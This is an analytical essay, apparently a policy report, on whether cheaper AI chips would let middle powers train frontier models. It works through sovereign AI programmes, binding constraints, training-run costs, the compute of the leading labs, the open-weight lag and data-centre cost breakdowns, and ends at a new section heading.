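# Would cheaper AI chips let middle powers train frontier models?

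## Sovereign AI programmes and what a binding constraint is

Sovereign AI is a government's effort to bring AI models, or the computing capacity behind them, wholly or partly under its own control. Dozens of governments now fund such efforts. Many are middle powers, meaning states with real economic or diplomatic weight other than the United States and China. Those two countries hold about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI, and their companies have made virtually all of the top-ranked models, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an online index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A frontier model is a general-purpose model about as capable as the best in the world at the time. Chips make up a large part of the cost of developing one, so some governments hope that cheaper chips would let them do so. This could work only if the price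 of chips is what prevents them now.

The term "sovereign AI" began to spread around 2020 in European debates about data protection. Dale (2025), in *Sovereign AI in 2025*, credits its wider use to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who took it up on an earnings call in November 2023. Huang had a commercial reason to like the idea, since governments are customers that can spend heavily. Dale defines the term strictly. A sovereign country controls everything from collecting data to running the finished system, and by that test China is arguably the only one. Most governments use the term more loosely. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) applies it to strategies that let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests, which is broad enough to cover almost any competent AI policy. The paper also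 defines middle powers as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI. Governments want to find out whether they can compete, and this definition assumes they can't, so the broader meaning of "middle power" given above is more useful.

Chatham House found a range of motives in the strategies it reviewed: national security, economic growth, better public services and the protection of national languages and values. Many of the strategies also reflect a fear of losing access. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel US-headquartered companies to hand over data they store abroad. In June 2026, Washington temporarily cut off foreign access to two leading American models. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) treats that episode as a warning to allies. But few of these motives require a frontier model. A health ministry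 worried about the CLOUD Act needs servers that no American company runs, and a modest model on those servers may be enough.

### Hosting, adapting and training

Governments use one label for three quite different undertakings.

Hosting means having a data centre on national soil, full of accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. From here on, "chip" means an accelerator. A foreign company may own the building, run it and rent out the capacity. Hosting is the most common form of sovereign AI. Infrastructure makes up 59 percent of the projects that CNAS tracks, against 32 percent for models and 9 percent for datasets, and the lead is growing. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) puts infrastructure at 80 percent of projects in the first half of 2026.

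Adapting means taking an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters so that others can run and change it, and training it a little further on local material. The adapted model may handle Thai or Greek much better than the original, at a small fraction of the cost of training from scratch. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by CNAS index co-author Pablo Chavez, breaks down the 50 model projects in the index's first edition. Forty disclosed how they built their models. Of those, 19 started from an existing open-weight model, 17 started from scratch, and 4 did both. Meta's Llama was the most common starting point.

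The third undertaking is training a frontier model, which takes more than training a model from scratch. From-scratch models had risen to about 40 percent of all sovereign model projects by mid-2026, largely because governments feared being cut off by foreign providers, but CNAS judges that all of them lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Smaller models can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss from-scratch model, to translate confidential documents, and it did this better than one of Meta's models.

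Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, draw a similar line. They think that states with little existing capability can gain control over data, governance, and how and where models run, but not the ability to train frontier models at the leaders' pace. To judge whether a large fall in chip prices would move that line, we need to know what inputs training a model requires.

### How a model is trained, and what it takes

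A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (the parameters, or weights) that turn an input into an output. Training means finding good values for these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the stages.

Developers first collect text, images and other data and clean them by removing duplicates and harmful material. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights slightly after each error to improve it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The resulting base model encodes broad knowledge but needs further training before it is ready for use. In this next stage, called post-training, developers train the model on chosen examples and reward it for good answers, such as a correct proof or a program that runs. Post-training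 takes less computing than pre-training but more human labour, although developers increasingly replace some of that labour with synthetic data generated by other models. A growing share of recent progress has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. They can easily undercount by including only the final training run, which produces the released model. Developers also need compute beforehand for experiments, failed attempts and making synthetic data, which together are called research compute. A country that can afford only the final run has to know in advance exactly what to run.

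One shortcut is distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have done this successfully with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. But distillation requires a stronger model to copy, so it can't by itself produce a model better than the best existing one. It suits a fast follower, a developer that reproduces what works at the frontier some months later and for less money.

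A country needs six inputs to train a frontier model. The first three are chips, electricity to run and cool them, and money for hardware, buildings and salaries. It also needs researchers who know how to run training at this scale, data to train on, and legal permission. Legal permission isn't part of a technical description of training, but the lack of it can stop a project. For a middle power, the most important kind is the export licence, which is a government's permission to sell a controlled product abroad, often with conditions attached.

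### The binding constraint

Economists call the input that sets the limit the binding constraint. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) applies the idea to poor countries, whose governments kept receiving long lists of desirable reforms. It advises them to look for the most binding constraint, the obstacle whose slight easing would bring the largest direct gain, rather than work through the list or start with the obstacle that looks largest. The paper uses τ for the size of an obstacle and λ for the direct gain from easing it slightly, and a large τ can go with a tiny λ. For example, abolishing very high taxes on foreign borrowing does almost nothing for growth if the main problem is that firms see little worth investing in.

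The idea applies even more strictly to a data centre than to an economy. Firms in an economy can often replace one input with another, whereas no quantity of chips makes up for missing electricity. As a first approximation:

usable capacity = the smallest of: power available; money ÷ cost per megawatt; chips licensed; chips delivered

with everything expressed in megawatts (MW), the usual measure of a data centre's size.

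A hypothetical country has the money to build 300 MW of AI computing capacity but can connect only 100 MW to its grid, so it builds 100 MW. Chips make up half the cost of each megawatt, and buildings, cooling and everything else make up the other half. If the price of chips halves, each megawatt costs a quarter less and the same budget would pay for 400 MW, but the country can still connect only 100 MW. Its government saves a quarter of the bill, and its researchers get no additional computing power.

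If the grid can instead supply 300 MW but the budget covers only 100 MW, the same price cut stretches the budget to about 133 MW, and the country builds a third more than before. Cheaper chips help in this case because money is the binding constraint, though they help much less than a "half-price" headline suggests.

In some cases, the price cut helps only partly. If a programme has money for 250 MW and power for 300 MW, the cut would stretch its budget to 333 MW, but it could build only 300 MW. Power would then be the binding constraint, and further price cuts would add no capacity.

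Researchers and data are not measured in megawatts, but they determine how good a model a given capacity will produce. A country may have chips ready but nobody who has run a large training job. The binding constraint also depends on the timescale. The treasury in the first case could spend its savings on a power station, if it can wait for one. Companies pay a great deal to avoid that wait. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100 MW data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its life, and that its owner should accept at least double American power prices to start a year sooner.

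The binding constraint also changes over time and differs between companies. Power was the most common limit on AI companies in 2024 and 2025, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), and in 2026 the limit shifted to chip production. Microsoft was still naming energy as its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI's executives said a few months later that theirs had become chips. A power shortage can also hide a chip shortage, because a company that expects to run short of power orders fewer chips.

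### Price, permission and delivery

Even if AI chips were cheaper, a government outside the United States would still face two other hurdles to installing more of them in a data centre.

An export licence is one example of a binding constraint. If Washington permits the sale of 20,000 chips, a lower price saves the buyer money but doesn't let it buy more.

Delivery is the other constraint, and it has been serious in 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. CNAS reports that TSMC has sold its capacity for the newest generation through 2028 and that a new factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. TSMC reportedly refused even Nvidia's request for more capacity. Long-term contracts tie up so much processor and memory production that extra supply is often unavailable at any price. The shortage has also affected rental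 prices. Renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023, cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier, although one would expect an ageing chip to get cheaper.

It matters why chip prices fall. New factories should lower prices and shorten waiting times together, whereas a government subsidy lowers what that government's own buyers pay without adding to the world's supply of chips. In that case, a middle power that places a modest order late may be able to afford the chips but have to wait two years for delivery.

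### Who is spending, and with whom

The best count of sovereign AI projects is CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), which covers projects outside the United States and China since December 2022. To qualify, a project needs material government support, an explicit national purpose and a real investment in computing, models or data. Projects with disclosed budgets need only $2 million of public money for infrastructure, or $250,000 for models or datasets. The index listed 139 projects in April 2026 and 184 in its August update.

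Many countries have sovereign AI programmes, but a few account for most of the money. Ten governments make up roughly 90 percent of the investment that CNAS could find in public documents, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone make up nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. These figures exclude undisclosed budgets, and they combine announced intentions, signed contracts and money already spent, because the underlying documents often don't distinguish them. The gap is so wide that it would probably remain under better accounting, and it affects how much lower chip prices would matter. Money is a plausible binding constraint for a country with $200 million to spend, but a much less obvious one for the Emirates.

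More than three-fifths of national AI infrastructure and model projects disclose at least one foreign partner. Four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all the projects have a disclosed American partner. "Partner" here includes any supplier whose technology a project critically depends on, even without a formal alliance. Of the infrastructure projects, 45 percent use Nvidia chips.

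Between April and August, the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent. That could be a first sign of independence, but part of the rise is probably due to projects that have not yet named their suppliers. One planned Spanish supercomputer lists only Spanish and EU bodies as partners, but it has not specified its chips, and their supplier is unlikely to be Spanish. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign computing project outside China doing without American technology in the near term, so these projects need permission to use that technology as well as power and money.

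Governments and their advisers favour three main responses to this dependence. The first is to import AI. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, advises leaders to secure access to frontier models and stop trying to own every model and data centre. The second is to pool resources. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others share major training runs and computing capacity while each controls its own applications. The third is to build nationally. According to Chatham House, the South Korean government's lead AI strategist has called for "full-stack" sovereignty, with no critical part of the system in foreign hands.

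## Set the target: what training at the frontier takes

A government that wants "a frontier model" may have one of three aims. It may want to train a single model close to the best available today. It may want to follow the frontier, repeatedly matching the leaders' models some months late. Or it may want to keep pace, so that its newest model each year is about as good as anyone's. The costs of these aims differ by a factor of a hundred or more, so a fall in chip prices could decide whether one is affordable and make no difference to another.

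### The price of a single run

AI companies usually keep the size of their training runs secret, so outsiders have had to guess. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American developer Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP (a hundred trillion trillion operations) in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models set new performance records. Kaplan also published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which records how well the company's base models predict text.

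The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification from the company. But "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. Nesov guesses that the first version of Fable used 3×10^26 FLOP, which would triple the prices below.

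To turn FLOP into dollars, we can use a formula from Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The peak is the chip's theoretical top speed, 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second for an H100. Utilisation is the share of that speed a training run achieves. It is below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. At 30 percent utilisation, one chip does about 1.07×10^18 useful operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 94 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the run would cost roughly $190 million. A cluster of 50,000 chips would finish it in 78 days.

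Denain and Wu treat utilisation of 15 to 35 percent and prices of $1.50 to $3 as plausible ranges. Across those ranges, the bill for the same run varies almost fivefold:

| Utilisation | Chip-hours | Days on 50,000 chips | Cost at $1.50 | Cost at $2 | Cost at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 187 million | 156 | $281 million | $374 million | $562 million |
| 30% | 94 million | 78 | $140 million | $187 million | $281 million |
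| 35% | 80 million | 67 | $120 million | $160 million | $241 million |

Utilisation matters as much as price. An inexperienced team that gets 15 percent of its chips' peak performance pays twice as much for the same run as a better team that gets 30 percent. Halving the rental price would only reduce its cost to what the better team pays at the original price.

Several things could push the cost outside the middle row. Reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training, uses chips much less efficiently than pre-training. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5 to 20 percent in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. If half of the 10^26 FLOP went into reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilisation, the cost would double to about $375 million. Rental prices have also risen by about 30 percent in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute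 (yet)* (2026), and a 30 percent rise from $2 would take the basic estimate to about $245 million. Engineers can lower the cost by storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which raises the chips' peak speed. With Denain and Wu's peak speed for this format, the cost falls to about $120 million.

A fair number of middle powers could afford even the high estimates. Hundreds of millions of dollars is a lot for a national AI programme, but it is less than many governments spend on a single large infrastructure project. If the aim were to perform 10^26 operations only once, most of the richer middle powers could afford it.

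Anthropic's figure describes only what Anthropic needed with its own methods. Sam McCandlish, another of its co-founders, attributes much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The company also believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. A newcomer that used the same number of FLOP with published methods would probably get a weaker model.

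Kaplan's data show that a model's capabilities can depend heavily on training method. Radar Digital reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. The gains came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training result than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 on the index against o3's 149. The test settings varied between models, so small differences mean little, but o3's 12-point lead is hard to dismiss, and a bigger pre-training run would not have closed the gap.

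### Why one run is not a programme

Most research compute goes to work other than the final training run. Denain and Wu estimated the proportions by comparing the spending of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, with the cost of the final runs behind the models each company released. Both companies had to publish their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

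The companies did not report the cost of those runs, so Denain and Wu estimated it by applying the formula above to estimates of each model's training FLOP. They matched each spending period to models released a quarter later, because developers pay for experiments months before a release. To measure the uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation and price. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024.

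Final training runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending, 22.6 percent of MiniMax's and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's. These shares are similar even though OpenAI spent far more, about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, compared with $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai over one-year periods that ran into 2025.

These percentages are rough. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12 percent, but that is too low because the total still includes the experiments behind them. Z.ai's disclosure covers only the computing it rented, so its true share is probably somewhat smaller than 12.3 percent. All three percentages are shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of the operations performed, because chips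 sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs.

If the final run costs $190 million, the three shares imply research compute of between about $830 million and $1.95 billion. This range is a rough guide at best. It may be too high for a single model, because a year of experiments normally serves several, or too low, because all three companies started the year with knowledge that a new national laboratory would lack. Still, a government that budgets only for the final run is likely to need four to ten times that amount.

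Followers might be able to skip much of this. If the leaders have tried ten approaches and one worked, followers need to run only that one. They can learn it from publications and rumours, or by distilling the leaders' models. If so, followers should devote a larger share of their research compute to final runs than leaders do. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to tell.

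The absolute sums are better evidence that a company can follow the frontier on a much smaller budget. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent one-fortieth to one-twentieth as much on research compute as OpenAI had in 2024, and both produced competitive open-weight models. In 2025, a company could follow the frontier with a computing budget of $150 million to $200 million a year. Whether that is still enough depends on how fast the leaders are moving.

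### What the leaders have

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of the five leading American labs at the end of 2025. It counts in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The estimates draw on the companies' disclosures of electrical power, financial filings and analysts' reports, and the ranges are wide:

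| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The range for Google DeepMind is especially wide because Google owns far more chips than its lab uses, and outsiders can't see how it divides them between the lab, its cloud customers and its other products. The estimate for OpenAI is firmer because the company has published its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing capacity grew faster than its power capacity, about 17-fold in two years, because newer chips do more computing per watt.

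A national cluster of 50,000 H100s, which would need 78 days for the run priced above, is about 3 percent the size of OpenAI's fleet. In 2025, OpenAI devoted roughly half of its computing to research and half to serving customers. If the entire research half worked on the same run, it could finish in less than five days. Those chips are spread over many sites and do other work, but the comparison shows that a leading lab can test many ideas in the time a national laboratory needs to test one.

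These figures are a year old. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than the $8.945 billion it spent in the first half of the year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). In all of 2023, the company spent $433 million. At the third-quarter rate, the $190 million run equals less than two days of Anthropic's compute spending.

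Much of that bill pays for serving customers, whose fees help to cover it. A government that only wanted to train models could leave this part out. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If it still splits its compute evenly between research and serving customers, research takes about $25 billion. This is a reasonable first estimate of what it costs to keep pace for one year, and the next year will cost more. Anthropic has already committed to $895.4 billion of future compute spending (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

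### Does the target move faster than national plans?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI strategy for middle powers, thinks any attempt by them to reach the frontier will fail because the frontier keeps moving. The computing capacity that will matter next year depends on construction that began some time ago. According to Leicht, the most ambitious middle-power projects aim to match the capacity America had last year, and America will have built more by the time they open. Leicht also doubts that a new technical approach could spare a country the expense, because finding one also takes computing power, and the big labs have introduced several new approaches themselves without losing their lead.

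The growth figures support Leicht's argument so far. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Suppose a government announces a data centre equal to the current record and takes two years to build it. If the trend holds, the record will have grown almost elevenfold by then, and the new centre will have about 9 percent of the capacity of the largest. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that models have also been improving faster, with the best score on its index of many benchmarks rising almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before.

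But this growth can't continue for long at the present rate. The leading labs have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. In Epoch AI's simple illustration, if OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20 percent of the world's AI computing and grow a third faster than the total, they will hold about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world makes chips. To keep quadrupling their capacity, they would need total investment in AI infrastructure to more than double every year, starting from around $1 trillion. So Leicht's moving target may well slow down around the end of the decade. But a country that had waited for this would gain little, because the leaders would by then have taken up most of the supply that others might have rented.

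A more serious objection to Leicht is that any given level of capability quickly becomes cheaper to reach. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) puts many benchmarks on a common scale and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, meaning that developers need about a sixth as much computing each year to train a model of the same quality. If that continues, a model that takes $190 million to train today will take about $30 million in one year and $5 million in two. This is a much larger saving than anyone expects from cheaper chips, so a government that wants one model as good as today's best, and doesn't need it immediately, should wait.

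The same improvement does less for a government that wants to follow the frontier, because the leaders benefit from it too. Suppose algorithms improve sixfold a year for everyone, and the leader's computing capacity grows fourfold, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025. The leader's effective computing then grows 24-fold a year. A follower with a flat budget gets the same sixfold gain, plus about 30 percent more computing per dollar as chips improve, so its effective computing grows roughly eightfold. If the follower starts with a tenth of the leader's capacity, it begins about nine months behind and loses another four months each year.

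If the follower's capacity doubled once and the leader got no such boost, the lag would shrink by less than three months, and the follower would lose that gain in about seven months. To hold its position, it would have to triple its spending every year. Half-price chips would help less than this doubling, since chips are only part of the cost of a data centre.

This calculation is generous to the follower because it assumes that the follower learns every new algorithm immediately, and crude because it assumes that capability depends only on effective compute. But it lends some support to Leicht's doubts about the economics of following. If a follower must spend a fixed percentage of what the leaders spend, its costs grow as fast as theirs. If the leaders triple their spending each year, a follower that spent $200 million on research compute in 2025 would need $600 million in 2026 and $1.8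 billion in 2027 to keep up. Meanwhile, most of the revenue goes to whoever has the best model. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* provides some evidence for this, reporting that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

### The short lag of open-weight models

Despite all this, followers have stayed close. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The average gap on Epoch's index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Leicht's description of open models as usually a generation behind is fair, but a generation now lasts only a few months.

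Four months probably understates how far behind the followers are. The lag was slightly longer than when Epoch AI last measured it, in October 2025. It also varies by subject. Epoch AI found that in October 2026 the best open-weight model for cyber capabilities, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind closed models. These measurements also compare only released models. Anthropic has trained stronger models that it hasn't released, so the followers are further behind what the leading labs have in-house.

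The four-month lag is also not a forecast for a middle power's own laboratory. Many of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot AI, which have experienced staff and a large home market. The from-scratch national models that CNAS tracks are much further behind.

Because the lag is short, any middle power can download a free model that is four months behind the frontier and adapt it, without paying for pre-training. A national programme that spends hundreds of millions a year to produce a model six or twelve months behind has therefore bought a worse model than the free one. That model may still be worth having, but the government has to justify it on grounds other than capability, such as trust in how it was made or fear that the free models will stop coming. Leicht takes that fear seriously, since Chinese companies might stop publishing their best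 models once other countries rely on them.

### When a lag matters

Winter-Levy and two co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment call the gap between the best AI systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". They argue that a middle power's strategy should depend on how large this premium is and how fast the frontier advances. A lag in months doesn't directly measure either, since a four-month lag matters little when models improve slowly and a good deal more when they improve twice as fast.

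The premium also depends on the job. The Swiss canton that translates its documents with a modest adapted model gains almost nothing from a better one once the translations are good enough. A bank's security team, however, has to keep up with its attackers. If they have the newest model and the bank has one with the cyber skills of six months ago, the bank may miss weaknesses that the attackers can find. Leicht extends this reasoning to companies in competitive markets, where a slightly better system could win the customer, and to government offices facing large numbers of AI-written filings and legal challenges. The security case seems the strongest of these. Most firms today are far from making full use of the models they already have, so a few months' delay at the frontier is not their main problem.

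The premium could grow. In Winter-Levy and co-authors' "Chokepoint World" scenario, progress is fast, large amounts of computing power bring dramatic gains, and labs learn to prevent distillation and protect their algorithms and data. The United States then restricts access to the strongest systems, as it did briefly in June 2026, and the gap between American and Chinese models widens.

This scenario shows a weakness in following as a national strategy. Followers stay close to the frontier because ideas leak, leading models can be distilled, and other developers publish their weights. If those channels stay open, following is fairly cheap, but a country can also get a good model without training its own. If they close, having a strong model of one's own becomes far more valuable, but a follower loses the means of building one. A government that funds a follower while the channels are open,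 to prepare for their closing, may find that its laboratory can't build a strong model once they close.

There is still a case for keeping a laboratory as insurance, because a country would be better placed after a sudden cut-off if it already had a working model and people who knew how to maintain it. Leicht accepts this much, and suggests that European allies could treat a company such as France's Mistral as a shared fallback, which might also help keep it in business.

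## Work out how much a chip price cut saves

A country that follows the frontier, or keeps a laboratory as insurance, has to pay for a data centre's worth of computing every year, whether it buys or rents. Chips make up about two-fifths of the yearly cost of a large modern data centre, so halving their price saves about a fifth of that cost.

### From purchase price to yearly cost

The best public starting point is Epoch AI's cost model for a hypothetical, typical American data centre with one gigawatt (1,000 MW) of computing equipment. In the model, a large cloud company owns the site, draws all its power from the grid and fills it with Nvidia GB200 NVL72 cabinets, which hold 72 chips each. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that such a site costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run.

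The owner pays the first sum once and the second every year, so adding them would make no sense. Epoch AI first turns the purchase costs into yearly ones with a capital recovery factor, which works like the fixed payment on a mortgage:

yearly cost = purchase cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly return that lenders and investors require, and n is the number of years the equipment or building lasts. Epoch AI's factor is 0.24 for servers and networking, and 0.13 for buildings. A billion dollars of servers therefore costs $240 million a year, and a billion dollars of buildings costs $130 million. If r is 9 percent, these factors mean that servers and networking last about five and a half years and buildings about fourteen.

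The total cost of ownership, which is the yearly cost with purchases spread out in this way, is $8.5 billion, or $8.5 million per megawatt. Servers account for 60 percent of it, or $5.1 billion, and dividing that by 0.24 gives their purchase price, about $21 billion. Networking must then cost about $3 billion up front, and buildings, cooling and electrical equipment about $14 billion, to match both the $38 billion up-front total and the $8.5 billion yearly total.

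### How much of a server is chips

A server also contains ordinary processors, storage, cabling and power supplies, none of which gets cheaper when Nvidia cuts its chip prices, so we need a second source to separate out the cost of the chips. The broker Bernstein priced the same type of cabinet in late 2025, as Investing.com reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Each cabinet cost about $5.9 million, including its share of the building and electrical equipment. The AI chips made up 39 percent of that, or about $32,000 each. Networking made up roughly 13 percent, ordinary processors 3 percent, and mechanical and electrical systems close to a third.

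Applying Bernstein's 39 percent to Epoch AI's $38 billion gives this breakdown:

| Item | Up front | Factor | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | $14.8 billion | 0.24 | $3.6 billion |
| Rest of the servers | $6.4 billion | 0.24 | $1.5 billion |
| Networking | $2.9 billion | 0.24 | $0.7 billion |
| Buildings, cooling, electrical equipment, land | $13.8 billion | 0.13 | $1.8 billion |
| Running costs | – | – | $0.9 billion |
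| Total | $38 billion | | $8.5 billion |

Chips are a slightly larger share of the yearly cost (42 percent) than of the purchase cost (39 percent) because they wear out or become obsolete faster than buildings. Electricity makes up about $0.6 billion of the running costs at American industrial prices, and a country with more expensive electricity would pay more.

Combining two sources this way is a little risky because people don't always mean the same thing by a gigawatt. Bernstein's total was $35 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but only about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, since cooling and other overheads use some of the supply. Percentages should carry over between estimates better than dollar amounts.

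Chips could also become a larger share of the cost. Nvidia estimates that a gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion, which Bernstein thinks reflects more expensive future generations of chips. If a gigawatt cost $55 billion and chips accounted for the whole difference from Epoch AI's figure, halving chip prices would save about 30 percent of the yearly cost. That is well above a fifth, but attributing the whole difference to chips is an extreme assumption, because newer chips also tend to need more expensive networking and cooling.

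### Half price, at cost and free

Nvidia reported a gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying the direct costs of making its products, of 74.8 percent for the quarter that ended in October 2026. If its chips earn the same margin as its other products, selling them at cost would cut their price by about three-quarters.

| Chip price | Yearly cost of the site | Saving | Extra capacity for the same yearly budget |
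|---|---|---|---|
| Today's price | $8.5 billion | – | – |
| Half price | $6.7 billion | 21% | 26% |
| At cost | $5.8 billion | 31% | 46% |
| Free | $4.9 billion | 42% | 72% |

The half-price case is fairly realistic. If a chip costs $25 to make and sells for $100, halving the price still leaves the seller a 50 percent margin. Bernstein assumes about that margin for custom chips, which companies such as Google design for particular kinds of work. It estimates that using them would cut a data centre's capital cost by about 19 percent, close to the 19.5 percent saved by halving the price of chips that make up 39 percent of that cost. So a government hoping for half-price chips is in effect hoping for strong competition to Nvidia, some of which already exists.

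Selling at cost is much less plausible. The direct costs don't include research or administration, which made up most of Nvidia's $9.2 billion of operating expenses that quarter. To cover these as well, Nvidia would have to charge about a third of today's price, and the saving for the data centre would be 28 percent. Nvidia expects its margin to slip to between 71 and 72 percent the following quarter, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), but this would change the at-cost saving by only about one percentage point.

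Nvidia also has little control over its suppliers' prices. Epoch AI found that high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor, now makes up 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52 percent in early 2024. If memory makers raised their prices, chips would cost more to make even if Nvidia gave up all its profit.

If the chips were free, the yearly bill would still be $4.9 billion, or 58 percent of the original. A government given a gigawatt of chips would have to spend about $23 billion on everything else before it could switch them on.

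Half-price chips would let a country build about 25% more computing power on the same budget, because chips are only part of the cost. The most common mistake is to apply the price cut to the whole budget, which would suggest that the country could build twice as much. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate it grows by 25% roughly every three months, so a country that got half-price chips but didn't keep expanding would soon lose its advantage.

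A price cut open to every buyer would also benefit the large cloud companies, which accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the third quarter of fiscal 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). They could also build 25% more capacity on the same budgets, so the ratio between their capacity and a middle power's would stay the same.

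### A cheaper chip is worth less than a better one

People often use "cheaper chips" to mean chips that do more computing for the same money. Suppose a new chip has the same price and power draw as the old one but does twice as much computing. A site full of these chips still costs $8.5 billion a year but does twice the work, so the cost of each computation falls by half. Halving the price of the old chip would save considerably less, because it would lower only the cost of the chips, while the faster chip also spreads the cost of buildings, networking and electricity over more computing.

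By the same reasoning, poor performance can cancel the savings from a cheaper chip. If a rival chip costs half as much as Nvidia's per megawatt but does 21 percent less computing with that megawatt, the site costs 21 percent less and produces 21 percent less, so the buyer saves nothing per unit of computing. If the chip does 30 percent less, the buyer would be better off paying Nvidia's full price. A country with a small grid connection has even more reason to care about computing per watt, because it can't make up for weaker chips by installing more of them.

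The price of a chip is therefore a poor guide for a procurement office. The office would do better to ask bidders for the yearly cost of a given amount of useful computing, including the building and the power, and to test their figures on the kind of training it plans to do. Software also affects the cost. If engineers need a year to make their programs run well on an unfamiliar chip, the country pays for a mostly idle data centre in the meantime.

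### From a data centre to a whole developer

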